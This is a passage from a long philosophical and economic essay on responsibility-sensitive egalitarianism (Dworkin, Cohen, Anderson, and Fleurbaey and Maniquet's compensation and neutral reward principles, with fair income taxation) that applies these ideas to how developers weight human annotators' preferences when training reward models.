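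She proposed what she called democratic equality, which aims to let people live together as equals, without some dominating or looking down on others. Society owes every citizen what she needs for this, such as health care, education and a decent income, even if she has made foolish choices. Beyond that, people pay for their own tastes. What someone is responsible for therefore depends on what she needs to live as an equal, rather than on what caused her disadvantage. Paul doesn't need a camera to be treated as an equal, so others owe him no subsidy, whether or not he chose to love photography or is glad that he does.

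Luck egalitarians can reply that they are describing only what equality requires, and that other values can limit it, as Cohen had said from the start. He joked about an official from the "Ministry of Equality" asking citizens whether they were unusually happy that day, and accepted that such intrusion could be a reason not to pursue equal welfare in full. He could also agree that we should rescue the driver, but out of charity. Anderson would presumably object, since she thinks the driver has a claim as a citizen and shouldn't have to depend on other people's kindness.

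Arneson replied by defending a version of the view that he thought avoided Anderson's criticisms. It gives priority to helping people who are badly off, and being responsible for their situation lowers that priority but doesn't necessarily remove it. The driver would probably still get help under this version. But officials would still have to judge how responsible people are for their own misfortunes, as Anderson complained, and this is hard when the evidence about someone's past choices is poor.

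Her own standard has gaps too. The course notes from Pomona College raise the question of what it offers people who couldn't live as social equals even with health care, such as some of those with terminal illnesses or severe mental disabilities. The notes suggest that there are humanitarian reasons to care for them that have nothing to do with equality. Someone also has to decide what people need to take part as equals, and a majority may easily mistake its own customs for needs and a minority's for expensive tastes. For example, a state that gives everyone Sunday off makes one religion's day of rest easy to observe, but leaves people who rest on another day to arrange their own time off.

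## Compensating for skill while respecting preferences

After choosing a responsibility cut, a theorist of fairness still has to decide who should receive how much. People differ in several traits at once, and a payment that makes up for poor health or a deprived childhood may also change what they get out of their effort or tastes. In the 1990s, economists began to work on this problem mathematically. They found that two principles behind many of the philosophers' theories can contradict each other. Fleurbaey and Maniquet's *Compensation and Responsibility* (2006) surveys these results, many of which are their own.

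Both principles concern something that society can hand out, such as money. Call a person's share of it x. She also has traits that nobody can transfer. She isn't responsible for trait y, which might be her health or the family she was born into. She is responsible for trait z, which might be her effort or her tastes. Her welfare, u, depends on all three. For any two people, i and j, the principles are:

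Compensation principle: if z_i = z_j, then u_i = u_j

Neutral reward principle: if y_i = y_j, then x_i = x_j

Under the compensation principle, people who differ only in traits they aren't responsible for should end up equally well off. The one exception is when someone is still better off than others even though she receives nothing, because society can't do any more to close the gap. Under the reward principle, people who differ only in traits they are responsible for should receive equal resources. This principle is neutral in that society neither adds to nor takes away from what people gain by their own effort or tastes.

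### An example that satisfies both principles

In Fleurbaey and Maniquet's first example, a person's welfare is u = (x + y)z, where x is the amount of a resource she receives, y is her social background and z is her effort. Background and effort can each be 1 or 3, and each of the four combinations describes a quarter of the population. There is an average of 4 units of the resource per person to share out.

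| Background (y) | Effort (z) | Policy A: x | Policy A: welfare | Policy B: x | Policy B: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (1) | Low (1) | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Poor (1) | High (3) | 5 | 18 | 8 | 27 |
| Rich (3) | Low (1) | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Rich (3) | High (3) | 3 | 18 | 6 | 27 |

Policy A makes x + y equal to 6 for everyone. Background then has no effect on welfare, and someone who makes three times the effort gets three times the welfare. No other policy satisfies both principles. Compensation requires people from poor backgrounds to get 2 units more than people from rich backgrounds who make the same effort. Neutral reward requires their shares not to depend on effort. Since the average share is 4, people from poor backgrounds must get 5 and people from rich backgrounds must get 3.

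Policy B also compensates fully for background, since people who make the same effort have the same welfare. But it moves resources from people who make little effort to people who make a lot. A utilitarian might defend this, because hard workers in the example get more welfare from each unit. With one person in each group, total welfare is 60 under policy B and 48 under policy A. Since both policies satisfy the compensation principle, it doesn't determine how much to reward effort, and a theory needs a further principle for that.

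### An example in which the principles conflict

The second example has the same four groups and the same 4 units per person, but welfare is now u = xz + y. Effort increases what a person gets from x but doesn't affect what she gets from her background.

| Background (y) | Effort (z) | Policy A1: x | Policy A1: welfare | Policy A2: x | Policy A2: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (1) | Low (1) | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
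| Poor (1) | High (3) | 4.333 | 14 | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| Rich (3) | Low (1) | 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Rich (3) | High (3) | 3.666 | 14 | 3.5 | 13.5 |

Policy A1 satisfies the compensation principle, because everyone who makes little effort has a welfare of 6 and everyone who makes a lot has 14. It violates neutral reward, because people from poor backgrounds receive different amounts depending on their effort. Policy A2 satisfies neutral reward, because it pays everyone from a poor background 4.5 and everyone from a rich background 3.5. But it leaves poor people who make little effort worse off than rich people who do the same, and it more than compensates poor people who work hard.

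No policy can avoid this conflict between compensation and neutral reward. A rich background adds 2 to welfare. Someone who makes little effort needs 2 extra units of x to make up for not having one, but someone who works hard needs only two thirds of a unit, because she gets three times as much welfare from each unit. Compensation therefore requires giving them different amounts of x for the same disadvantage, while neutral reward requires giving them the same amount. The conflict didn't arise in the first example because one unit of x always made up for one unit of y, however hard people worked.

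Fleurbaey and Maniquet give reasons to doubt that compensation should come first. Under policy A1, a poor person who makes little effort gets more than a poor person who works hard, because low effort makes help less effective. A payment meant to make up for the first person's background therefore partly makes up for her low effort, for which she is responsible.

Their third example supports the opposite conclusion. Welfare is u = x + yz, where x is the units a person receives and yz is the product of her background and effort, so effort raises welfare more for people from better backgrounds. A neutral policy could give 6 units to everyone from a poor background and 2 to everyone from a rich one. If a poor person goes from low to high effort, her welfare rises from 7 to 9. If a rich person does the same, it rises from 5 to 11. The poor person didn't choose to gain so little from her effort,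 and a policy that ignores effort doesn't correct this. I think this is a good reason not to give neutral reward automatic priority either.

### Two people who value the same handicap differently

Fleurbaey and Maniquet offer a second reading of the conflicting example, in which z measures a taste. Suppose x is money and y is how well a person can hear. Two people have equally poor hearing. One loves music and would need 2 units of money to make up for the loss. The other prefers reading, cares more about what money can buy, and would need only two thirds of a unit. Both have made the same effort, and neither is wrong about what hearing is worth to her.

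On this reading, policy A1 pays the music lover 5 and the reader 4.333, so it values the same handicap differently according to each person's own view of it. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs criticised the compensation principle for this, and Fleurbaey and Maniquet note that society might instead base its payments on one consistent valuation. But somebody would have to choose that valuation, and if it were the reader's, the music lover could fairly complain that her payment reflects what deafness would mean to someone else.

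Effort and taste enter the formula in the same way, but the objection to policy A1 sounds quite different depending on which one we consider. It seems reasonable to deny someone extra money because she is lazy, but less so because she loves music. Even Dworkin, who holds people responsible for their tastes, counts poor hearing as a handicap, and the size of that handicap is hard to judge without knowing what the person wants to hear.

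### Why envy can be unavoidable

The envy test that Dworkin used had been familiar to economists since the 1960s. Applied only to x, it would force everyone's share to be equal, since everybody wants more money, and would rule out all compensation. Fleurbaey and Maniquet therefore apply it to x and y together. Nobody should prefer another person's combination of money and hearing, or of money and background, to her own:

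u_i(x_i, y_i) ≥ u_i(x_j, y_j) for every pair of people i and j

Here u_i means welfare as determined by person i's own effort or tastes. This condition implies both principles. If two people have the same z, they rank all combinations alike, so one will envy the other unless they are equally well off. If they have the same y, whoever receives less x will envy the other, so their shares of x must be equal.

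In the first example, policy A passes the test. In the second, every policy fails it. Compare a poor person who makes little effort, and receives x_p, with a rich person who works hard, and receives x_r. The poor person doesn't envy the rich one if

x_p + 1 ≥ x_r + 3, so x_p must be at least x_r + 2.

The rich person doesn't envy the poor one if

3x_r + 3 ≥ 3x_p + 1, so x_p can be at most x_r + 2/3.

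No number can exceed x_r by at least 2 and also by at most two thirds, so any payment large enough to satisfy the poor person makes the rich one envious. An even simpler case is two people who would each prefer the other's trait at any level of x. Giving one of them more only makes the other more envious.

Economists responded by looking for weaker tests. Some rules reduce the number of cases of envy, or the largest payment anyone would need to stop being envious. Van Parijs proposed that society should at least avoid situations in which everybody agrees that one person is worse off than another. If payments depend only on background in the second example, his test requires people from poor backgrounds to get between two thirds of a unit and 2 units more than people from rich ones. Below that range, everybody thinks people from poor backgrounds are worse off, and above it, everybody thinks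 people from rich backgrounds are. Policy A2 passes because the difference is 1, but many other policies pass too.

### Conditional equality and egalitarian equivalence

Two more precise rules each satisfy one of the principles in full. One of them, conditional equality, values everyone's situation using a single reference taste or level of effort. In the second example, society picks a reference value z* and makes x_i × z* + y_i equal for everyone. Setting z* at 2, halfway between the two actual levels, gives policy A2. People with the same y always receive the same x, so the rule satisfies neutral reward. But it guarantees full compensation only among people with the reference taste.

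Egalitarian equivalence uses a reference trait instead. Society picks a reference background y*, and finds a share x* such that everybody is exactly as well off, by her own standards, as she would be with x* and y*. In the second example:

x_i × z_i + y_i = x* × z_i + y*

Setting y* at 2 gives an x* of 4 and results in policy A1. People with the same z always end up equally well off, so the rule satisfies the compensation principle. It guarantees equal resources only among people with the reference trait.

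The choice of reference makes a considerable difference, as we can see by working out the shares for other values:

| Rule and reference | Poor, low effort | Poor, high effort | Rich, low effort | Rich, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional equality, z* = 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Conditional equality, z* = 3 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Egalitarian equivalence, y* = 1 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 2.67 | 4 |
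| Egalitarian equivalence, y* = 3 | 5.33 | 4 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Conditional equality treats poor backgrounds as a greater handicap if the reference person makes little effort. Egalitarian equivalence is more generous to people who make little effort if the reference background is rich. Choosing the reference in either rule therefore involves a value judgement, though it looks like a technical choice.

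One way to avoid imposing a single taste on everyone is to calculate the shares using each person's taste in turn, then average the results. In the example, this gives 4.67 to people from poor backgrounds and 3.33 to people from rich ones. Averaging is more democratic than letting an official choose z*, although a minority's view of a handicap will have little effect on the result.

Applying either rule requires knowing only how each person ranks combinations of x and y, so nobody has to measure happiness. Suppose two people agree about how much money would make up for poor hearing, but one of them is gloomier and gets less welfare from everything. Both rules treat them alike. This fits Dworkin's view that Jack doesn't owe Jill anything merely because she thinks less of her life. Fleurbaey and Maniquet find this result somewhat paradoxical, because they set out to make people equally well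 off and ended with rules that don't compare people's welfare.

### Skilled and unskilled workers

Work is the standard application. More skilled people produce more in an hour, and people also differ in how much they mind working. Economists in this literature usually compensate for differences in skill and hold people responsible for their taste for leisure. In the simplest models, a person's hourly wage equals what she produces in an hour, so wages reflect skill, and her choice of hours at a given wage reflects her taste.

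In 1974, the economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler showed that in some such societies, no efficient division is free of envy. A division is efficient if nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. It is free of envy if nobody would prefer another person's combination of working hours and consumption to their own. Without the efficiency requirement, envy would be easy to avoid, for example if nobody worked or consumed anything.

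An example from Fleurbaey and Maniquet, with its figures converted into pounds, explains why. Two people are skilled and can each produce £160 of goods in a day. Two others are unskilled and can't produce anything. One skilled and one unskilled person mind work a little, and would work a full day for £40. The other two mind it more and would want £80. It is efficient for both skilled people to work all day, because each produces goods worth more than the payment they would accept, and for the unskilled people not to work. This gives the four people £320 to divide.

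Compensation requires the skilled person to get £40 more than the unskilled one, to make up for the day's work, if both mind work a little, and £80 more if both mind it more. But neutral reward requires the two skilled people to receive the same amount as each other, since they do the same work with the same skill, and the two unskilled people to receive the same amount as each other. The difference between skilled and unskilled would then have to be both £40 and £80.

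The two compromise rules divide the money as follows, if egalitarian equivalence makes everyone as well off as with a fixed income and no work, and conditional equality values a day's work at £60:

| Person | No redistribution | Egalitarian equivalence | Conditional equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, minds work a little | £0 | £50 | £50 |
| Unskilled, minds work more | £0 | £50 | £50 |
| Skilled, minds work a little | £160 | £90 | £110 |
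| Skilled, minds work more | £160 | £130 | £110 |

Under egalitarian equivalence, all four are as well off as if they had £50 and didn't work. But one skilled worker gets £40 less than her colleague for the same job, because she minds it less. Under conditional equality, the colleagues receive equal pay. After subtracting the money that would compensate each of them for the day's work, the one who minds the work less is £20 better off than her unskilled counterpart, and the one who minds it more is £20 worse off than hers.

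Egalitarian equivalence could instead use a full day's work as its reference. Each skilled person would then get £110, while the unskilled person who minds work a little would get £70 and the other £30. The two unskilled people would receive different incomes because they feel differently about work that neither can usefully do. This is hard to defend and shows how far the rule can depart from neutrality.

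Conditional equality has a different weakness. If the reference person doesn't mind work at all, everyone gets £80, and the skilled person who minds it most is no better off than if she neither worked nor consumed anything. With more unskilled people to support, she would be even worse off. Dworkin and the economist Hal Varian objected to a rule of this type, and the problem is known as the "slavery of the talented". If the reference person would need £160 to make up for a day's work, nobody gets any compensation for low skill. Fleurbaey and Maniquet report that only one conditional equality rule always keeps skilled people from ending up worse off than with no work and no consumption, and that rule does nothing about unequal skills. Egalitarian equivalence with no work as its reference gives skilled people this protection and still compensates the unskilled.

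### What fair taxes would look like

A tax office can't apply these rules directly because it usually sees how much people earn, but not their skill or how hard they work. Someone with a low wage and long hours may earn the same as someone with a high wage and short hours, much as a careful annotator and a careless one can make the same choices. The best available tax has to treat these two earners alike, even if only one has a claim to compensation.

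Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2018), in *Optimal Income Taxation Theory and Principles of Fairness*, therefore look for a way to compare people that respects their preferences and can rank whole tax systems. They score each person by the lump sum that would be just as good for her as her actual hours and consumption, if she could also work as much as she liked at some reference wage with no further tax. A higher score means she is counted as better off. If everyone has the same reference wage, two people with the same preferences get the same score exactly when they are equally satisfied, so raising the lowest score compensates for unequal skill. Neutrality between people with the same skill holds fully only if their wage equals the reference wage.

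The same calculation can also justify having no redistribution. If we use each person's actual wage instead of a common one, everybody's score is zero when nobody pays tax, and any transfer makes somebody's score negative. Even a government that gave absolute priority to the person with the lowest score would then leave market incomes alone. So a commitment to helping the worst off implies very little about taxes until we specify how to determine who is worst off.

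The most concrete recommendations concern people on low wages. In *Preference responsibility versus poverty reduction in the taxation of labor incomes*, Henry de Frahan and Maniquet (2021) look for the best tax for a society that wants to reduce poverty and treats people with the same wage alike, whatever their preferences. They find that low earners should face zero or negative marginal tax rates, meaning that they keep all of each extra pound they earn or also receive a government top-up. They also find that many people would choose to earn exactly as much as the hardest-working households on the minimum wage.

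With US economic data and a particular assumption about the form of people's preferences, the formula roughly reproduces the current US tax schedule for households with at least one child. Henry de Frahan and Maniquet conclude that fairness principles can help explain why actual taxes differ from what the usual theory recommends. The match is suggestive, but a tax system can have this shape for reasons unrelated to fairness, such as which groups vote. The match is also limited to households with children.

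Ooghe, Schokkaert and Serruys (2023), in *Fair Earnings Tax Reforms*, show that the fairness of a tax reform depends on how far society should compensate for unequal skill, a question they leave open. They measure how far each person is from what she would have in a fair society, and assess four hypothetical reforms using data on single Belgians without children. If society wants little compensation, people with high earnings are the most unfairly treated, and lowering their taxes makes the system fairer. If it wants a lot, the working poor are the most unfairly treated, provided that everyone freely chose her hours.

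The result depends on that last condition. If unemployment is voluntary, unemployed people have exchanged income for free time, and they rank as the least unfairly treated group. But when Ooghe and colleagues allow for people who want a job and can't get one, the unemployed become the most unfairly treated group under a wide range of ethical assumptions, and the reform that pays them more brings the largest improvement. Their hours and incomes are the same in both calculations, but in the second the researchers treat not working partly as a lack of opportunity instead of just a taste for leisure.

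### Roemer's comparison by rank

The economist John Roemer takes a different approach, partly because he objects to holding people responsible for their preferences. In *Inequality of Opportunity*, Roemer and Trannoy distinguish the preference view of responsibility, which they attribute to Dworkin and Fleurbaey, from the control view of Cohen and Roemer. The control view holds people responsible for their choices but not for their luck. Roemer (2002) nevertheless thinks Dworkin came much closer than Rawls to the right account of how responsibility should limit equality.

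Roemer's method sorts people into types by circumstances such as their parents' education. Within each type, it ranks them by an outcome such as income and treats this rank as a measure of effort. A woman who earns more than 70% of people with poorly educated parents therefore counts as having made as much effort as a man who earns more than 70% of people with well-educated parents, even if he earns twice as much. Because every type has the same spread of ranks, a gap between the average incomes of two types never counts as a difference in effort. If children of poorly educated parents tend to work shorter hours because of how they grew up, the method treats that tendency as part of their circumstances.

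To assess a policy, Roemer would find the type with the lowest outcome at each rank and average these lowest outcomes across all ranks. He and his colleagues applied the method to income taxes in ten countries in 2003, using parents' education as the only circumstance and counting everything else that affected income as effort. This was probably unavoidable with the data they had, but it means someone with a rare natural talent would appear to have tried very hard compared with others of her type.

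Averaging across ranks also replaces neutral reward with a utilitarian principle, which can be harsh on people who make little effort. In the first example, where welfare is (x + y)z, policy A scores 12, the average of 6 and 18, and policy B scores 15. Fleurbaey and Maniquet's 2006 survey describes a third policy that scores 15.5. It gives nothing to people who make little effort, 9 units to hard workers from poor backgrounds and 7 to hard workers from rich ones. Among people who make little effort, those from poor backgrounds end up with a welfare of 1 and those from rich backgrounds with 3, so the policy doesn't fully compensate for background either. This problem depends on some people gaining more welfare from each unit than others, so it largely disappears when the outcome is income and a one-pound transfer raises anyone's income by one pound.

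In *Equal Opportunity, Reward and Respect for Preferences*, a reply to Roemer, Fleurbaey (2012) stresses respect for people's preferences as a guide to how effort should be rewarded. He also raises the concern about harshness towards those who make poor use of their opportunities, and discusses Roemer's objection to holding people responsible for their preferences. Fleurbaey and Maniquet describe the disagreement in more detail in their tax survey. If everyone has the same circumstances and the outcome is income, the best policy by Roemer's criterion is the one that maximises total income. That could be a policy that gets people to work longer, even if they would all rather have the time. Roemer could avoid this by using satisfaction as the outcome, but he recommends against applying his method to satisfaction.

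The tax survey also explains why an upbringing that shapes someone's preferences causes difficulty for both sides. If the outcome is income, having learnt to expect little from work can be a handicap, because it leads people to earn less. But it doesn't stop them from satisfying the preferences it produced, since someone who wants short hours and has them is getting what she wants. To treat her upbringing as a disadvantage, Fleurbaey and Maniquet would have to say that it distorted her preferences, and then judge her situation by the preferences she would have had without it. They note that economists who work on fairness have been reluctant to do this, because it means overruling what people actually want.

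This seems a good reply to Roemer where people have simply chosen time over money, but it is less convincing where we have specific evidence that hardship or poor information produced the choice. Roemer's method also has trouble with these cases, because it corrects for average differences between types and doesn't identify which members of a type would have wanted something else.

The formal theory doesn't determine which preferences belong under y and which under z. Fleurbaey and Maniquet point out that y can include any trait, even one that affects how satisfied people feel, and that the dividing line "has to be decided outside the model". Suppose a man stops work at noon every day. If he stops because he loves fishing, most of these economists would count his short hours as a taste and put them under z. If he stops because his back hurts, his pain belongs under y, and others may owe him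 compensation. Cohen might also put some of the love of fishing under y if the man never chose it. If every trait is under y, the compensation principle requires equal welfare for everyone. Putting every trait under z instead means that neutral reward requires equal shares of x, however badly off some people are.

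## Applying the distinction to people who give feedback

Economists who work on fairness usually favor compensating people for low skill but not for the results of their tastes. A developer could treat annotators in a similar way. An annotator's preferences correspond to the rewards in the choice formula, and her skill at expressing them corresponds to her reliability, beta. If she reads the answers in her second language on a small phone, her choices will follow her preferences less closely, through no fault of her own. The developer would correct for her low reliability and leave her preferences alone.

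This is only an analogy. Society hands out money, whereas the developer hands out influence over a reward model's scores. The terms match up roughly like this:

| In theories of fairness | In a reward model |
|---|---|
| Resources, such as money | Influence over the scores |
| Skill, for which a person isn't responsible | Reliability |
| Taste, for which many theories hold her responsible | The reward she attaches to each answer |
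| Compensation principle | People who want something equally strongly move the scores equally, however reliable they are |
| Neutral reward principle | Equally reliable people get the same weight, whatever they want |

In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, the computer scientists Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) had already borrowed the responsibility cut and applied it to people about whom a program makes decisions, such as employees whose salaries it sets. They divide the program's data about an employee into features she is accountable for, such as experience, and features she isn't, such as race. They hold that employees who differ only in features of the second kind should have the same prospects, and they leave it to experts and the people affected to decide which features belong in each group. With annotators, the cut between reliability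 and reward looks easier to make, because the choice formula already contains a separate term for each.

### Equal influence for unequal skill

Suppose half of the annotators prefer a short answer, A, and the other half prefer a detailed one, B. Both groups care equally, so the reward gap between A and B is 1 for people who like brevity and −1 for people who like detail. The brevity group has a reliability of 2. The detail group is reading in a second language and has a reliability of 0.5. The choice formula then gives:

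Brevity group: P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(2 × 1) = 88%

Detail group: P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(0.5 × −1) = 38%

Together, they choose A 63% of the time. An ordinary reward model, which treats everyone's reliability as 1, would fit this by scoring A about 0.53 higher than B. But the preferences balance exactly, and A scores higher only because the people who want it are better at clicking on what they want.

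To correct for this, the developer infers the number inside the sigmoid from each group's choices, which is 2 for the brevity group and −0.5 for the detail group. Dividing by reliability gives 1 and −1, which average to zero and restore the tie. The compensation and neutral reward principles don't conflict here, because dividing by reliability gives equal influence to people who care equally and treats equally reliable people alike whatever they prefer.

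The correction also magnifies chance variation, because it divides by a small number. The developer would need about seven times as many comparisons from the detail group to measure its reward gap as precisely as the brevity group's. He could instead have the answers translated or pay for more reading time. Either option is probably better where it is possible, because it improves the evidence and doesn't require him to guess how bad the evidence was.

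Developers usually give unreliable annotators less influence, as the method of Shejole and colleagues does. That makes sense if all annotators want the same thing, but if groups want different things, it moves the scores towards what the reliable annotators like. So before correcting anything, developers have to know whether they want evidence on a common question or want to give each annotator a say.

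### Low reliability or weak preference?

Someone who likes brevity could object that the detail group isn't unreliable at all. Its members may read perfectly well and hardly mind which answer they get. In that case, the correction takes influence away from people who care a lot and gives it to people who care little. Once again, the choices fit more than one combination of reliability and reward gap:

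| Assumed reliability of the brevity and detail groups | Reward gap, brevity group | Reward gap, detail group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0.5 | 1 | −1 | Tie |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | −0.5 | A ahead by 0.75 |
| 4 and 0.25 | 0.5 | −2 | B ahead by 0.75 |

Under the assumptions in every row, the two groups would choose A 88% and 38% of the time, respectively. A developer could therefore conclude from the same clicks that the short answer is better, that the detailed answer is better, or that neither is, depending on what the developer assumes about reliability.

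Test items with planted mistakes help somewhat. Suppose the brevity group picks the accurate answer 88% of the time and the detail group 62% of the time. That fits reliabilities of 2 and 0.5 if both groups care equally about accuracy, with a reward gap of 1 for each. But perhaps the detail group cares less about small factual slips. The developer can't compare the groups' reliability without assuming that they care equally about something.

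Harsanyi's *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977) defends this sort of assumption, although its subject is comparing people's welfare. Under what he called the similarity postulate, we should assume that two people would react to the same situation in much the same way, once we have allowed for differences in taste, education and so on. He accepted that nobody could verify this, since nobody observes another person's feelings directly, but he thought it arbitrary to suppose hidden differences without evidence. He pointed out that we rely on the same postulate when we assume that other people have feelings at all.

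The postulate gives the developer some support for the correction if he knows that the detail group is reading in a second language. That could explain the group's lower score on the test items, so he doesn't have to assume that its members are indifferent to accuracy. If both groups read under the same conditions, he has no such explanation, and the correction starts to look like a way of favouring whichever group he thinks deserves more influence.

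Harsanyi also thought that people's willingness to take risks shows how strongly they want things. If a man pays $5 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000, the win must matter to him at least 1,000 times as much as the $5, although it is only 200 times as much money. A developer could, for example, ask annotators how high a risk of a vague answer they would accept in return for a friendlier tone. That would measure how much each annotator cares about tone compared with vagueness. The developer would still need the similarity postulate to compare an annotator with anyone else, and an annotator who reads carelessly may answer questions about risk carelessly too.

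Roemer compares people's effort by ranking them within their own group. A developer who asks annotators to mark how strongly they prefer an answer could likewise count each mark by its rank within the annotator's group. This would be useful if one group avoids the ends of the scale out of politeness, but if that group really cares less, it would erase that difference too.

### Equal accuracy and equal influence

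In *From Efficiency to Equity*, Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues (2024) define a fair preference model as one that is equally accurate at predicting the choices of everyone who gives it feedback. They compute the model's error for each person, then apply measures that economists use for income inequality, such as the Gini coefficient. They also look at the error for the worst-served person, which they connect with Rawls's concern for the worst off. One of their datasets contains 19,990 comparisons of street views in Montreal, made by 22 people chosen for their diversity.

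This is a sensible check for a model that ignores somebody, but equal accuracy isn't the same as equal influence. In the example with A and B, a model that knew exactly what each group wants would predict the brevity group's choices 88% of the time and the detail group's only 62% of the time, because the detail group's clicks are more erratic. Treating the detail group better could not close that gap of 26 percentage points, and the easiest way to close it would be to predict the brevity group's choices less accurately. In Heidari and colleagues' scheme, requiring equal accuracy assumes that everyone is due the same result, which is hard to achieve when some people's choices are less predictable than others'. It would be fairer to compare the model's accuracy for each person with how often that person repeats their own choices.

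For most of the well-known datasets, outsiders can't check either figure. Gowaikar and colleagues point out that several of them, including Anthropic's published comparisons, don't identify which annotator made which choice. In papers on rewards, "fair" may mean something unrelated to annotators. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for rewards that are spread evenly across kinds of data, such as long and short answers.

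### Where the analogy fails

Louis, who trained himself to like claret, can spend his fair share on it without anyone else having to drink it. Theories of fairness can therefore be limited to how much he gets and who pays, and a society can leave his taste to him even if everyone finds it ridiculous.

An annotator's preference, by contrast, affects many other people, because they share the reward model. Fairness theory can support the claim that reading slowly shouldn't reduce her influence, but it doesn't explain why her liking for plain speech should influence the answers other people get at all. A developer needs a separate reason for that, such as her taste being good evidence of what users like.

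BLTC Research's *Preference* explains that Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he argued that a society that respects people equally should count only the personal ones. An annotator who doesn't want swearing in her own answers has a personal preference. If she doesn't want anyone to receive answers with swearing, her preference is external, but she may click the same way in both cases.

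Dworkin developed the argument in a 1981 essay on whether people have a right to pornography. He imagines that many people love Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. Suppose Sarah and Tom want the last place on a course equally strongly. Four neighbours don't want the place, but each would be half as pleased as Sarah if she got it. If we add up all these preferences, Sarah's claim is three times as strong as Tom's, only because more people are fond of her.

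According to Dworkin, a utilitarian who counts the neighbours' wishes contradicts himself. Adding up preferences is attractive because it treats everyone as equals. People who love Sarah want her to count for more than others, just as a Nazi wants Jews to count for less. A utilitarian has to regard both views as false, so he can't also think justice requires him to satisfy those wishes.

This may not be a contradiction. If officials counted the Nazi's preference along with everyone else's and it won, the rule would still have given each person the same weight. Dworkin accepts something like this for a modest theory that only settles how a society chooses its constitution, but he denies it for a full theory of justice. His argument is most relevant to developers who defend a pooled reward model by saying it treats everyone equally. They would struggle to explain why it should also learn some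 annotators' wish that other people count for less.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody's preferences count twice in the sum, and that leaving out the wishes of Sarah's friends counts those friends too little. Dworkin conceded that Hart would have had a point about votes, but replied that preferences aren't like votes. If the government ignores someone's wish about Sarah, all of that person's other wishes stay in the sum, so they have no less for themselves.

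Annotation is more like voting. An annotator has one click for each comparison, and that click may combine what she wants for herself with what she thinks of other people. A developer who discards the click because of her opinion of others also discards what she wants for herself. It would be better to ask her separately which answer she would like to receive and which answer she thinks others should be able to receive, although her reply to one question may well influence her reply to the other.

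### Which preferences have a claim at all?

Rawls and Harsanyi would also exclude some preferences, but on different grounds. Rawls looked at what satisfying a preference would involve. Some people enjoy discriminating against others or seeing them less free. Philosophers call these preferences offensive tastes. Rawls argued that interests that require injustice have no value, so they carry no weight at all against the victims' interests.

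Harsanyi would ignore preferences motivated by sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if someone would still have them after learning all the facts and thinking carefully. He based morality on general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt another out of spite. He added that such a person remains a member of the moral community, though "not with his whole personality". For a developer, this suggests discounting an annotator's hostile judgement and keeping their other work.

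The three tests agree about simple cases, but not about all of them:

| Annotator's preference | Dworkin's personal preferences | Rawls | Harsanyi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swearing in answers to her own questions | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Patient, generous answers for strangers | Excluded | Counts | Counts |
| Answers that belittle an ethnic group, because she enjoys them | Excluded as far as it concerns the group's standing | Excluded | Excluded |
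| No dating advice for gay people, because she sincerely thinks it bad for them | Excluded | Probably excluded, because it denies them equal treatment | Counts, because it isn't hostile |

Dworkin's test seems too strict about the annotator who wishes strangers well. His 1981 essay clarifies that he opposed using the number of people who hold a moral view as part of the case that the view is right. He had no objection to citizens who vote for foreign aid out of a sense of fairness, and thought a democracy depended on them. The annotator's kindness could therefore give the developer an argument for patient answers, and the developer should accept that argument if it is good, regardless of how many annotators share it.

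Harsanyi's test has the opposite problem, because people can want to restrict others' lives without malice. It is also hard to use, since a click made out of spite looks the same as one made out of goodwill. Harsanyi acknowledged that his list wasn't a full theory of which interests are legitimate, and said such a theory would be a major step forward.

### Testing the exclusions on a contested question

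Dworkin and Hart argued about whether a rule against counting external preferences would imply that something was wrong with England's 1967 repeal of its laws against sex between men. Hart suggested that the disinterested wishes of heterosexual liberals had tipped the balance towards repeal. Dworkin answered that the liberals had argued for reform because it was just, not because many people wanted it, and that their case would have been equally strong if hardly any heterosexuals had agreed. By contrast, he thought the case for keeping the ban depended on the majority's disapproval of how other people lived. He proposed a right to moral independence, under which nobody should be worse off merely because others think badly of the way he leads his own life.

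This gives a fairly clear answer about the annotator who wants chatbots to refuse dating advice to gay people. Developers should discount her view, even if most annotators share it, because it concerns how gay people lead their own lives and the refusal would have no other justification. People who don't accept the right to moral independence will disagree, and in many countries they may be a majority.

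Abortion is a harder case. Suppose a woman in a country where abortion is legal asks a chatbot how to arrange one. One annotator, Maria, believes that abortion kills a person and prefers a refusal. Another, Jo, believes that women have a right to choose and prefers a full answer. Neither is asking for herself, so both have external preferences, and a developer who follows the 1977 version of Dworkin's test would count neither. That leaves the personal preferences of the women who ask, who presumably want an answer, so Jo gets the result she wanted even though her view didn't officially count.

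Maria could fairly complain that this isn't neutral, because she thinks someone else's life is at stake, not only how a woman leads her own. The right to moral independence doesn't determine who counts as someone else. Rawls's test has the same gap, since we can't tell whether satisfying a preference would be unjust until we know whether abortion is unjust. Harsanyi would presumably count both annotators' preferences, since neither is malicious, so the result would depend on how many people like each of them happened to do the labelling.

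So the exclusions work when people disagree about how somebody should live her own life, but they don't settle a disagreement about who is being harmed. The developer can't avoid that moral question by filtering preferences. He could argue for an answer openly, or let a representative group decide, as Coyne recommends for political controversies. Dworkin's argument is compatible with such a vote if the members are judging what would be right, but it implies that they shouldn't treat anyone's disgust, including their own, as a reason.

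Many objections come from mixed motives. People who don't want explicit posters on their street may look down on those who enjoy them, or they may simply care about their own surroundings and what their children see. Dworkin doubted that anyone could separate these motives. He would allow limits on public display but not on private use, as long as even the people affected didn't consider the damage serious. A developer could similarly let annotators' dislike of crude language influence answers to people who haven't asked for it, but not fiction that an adult has asked the chatbot to write.

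### Expensive taste or unfair burden?

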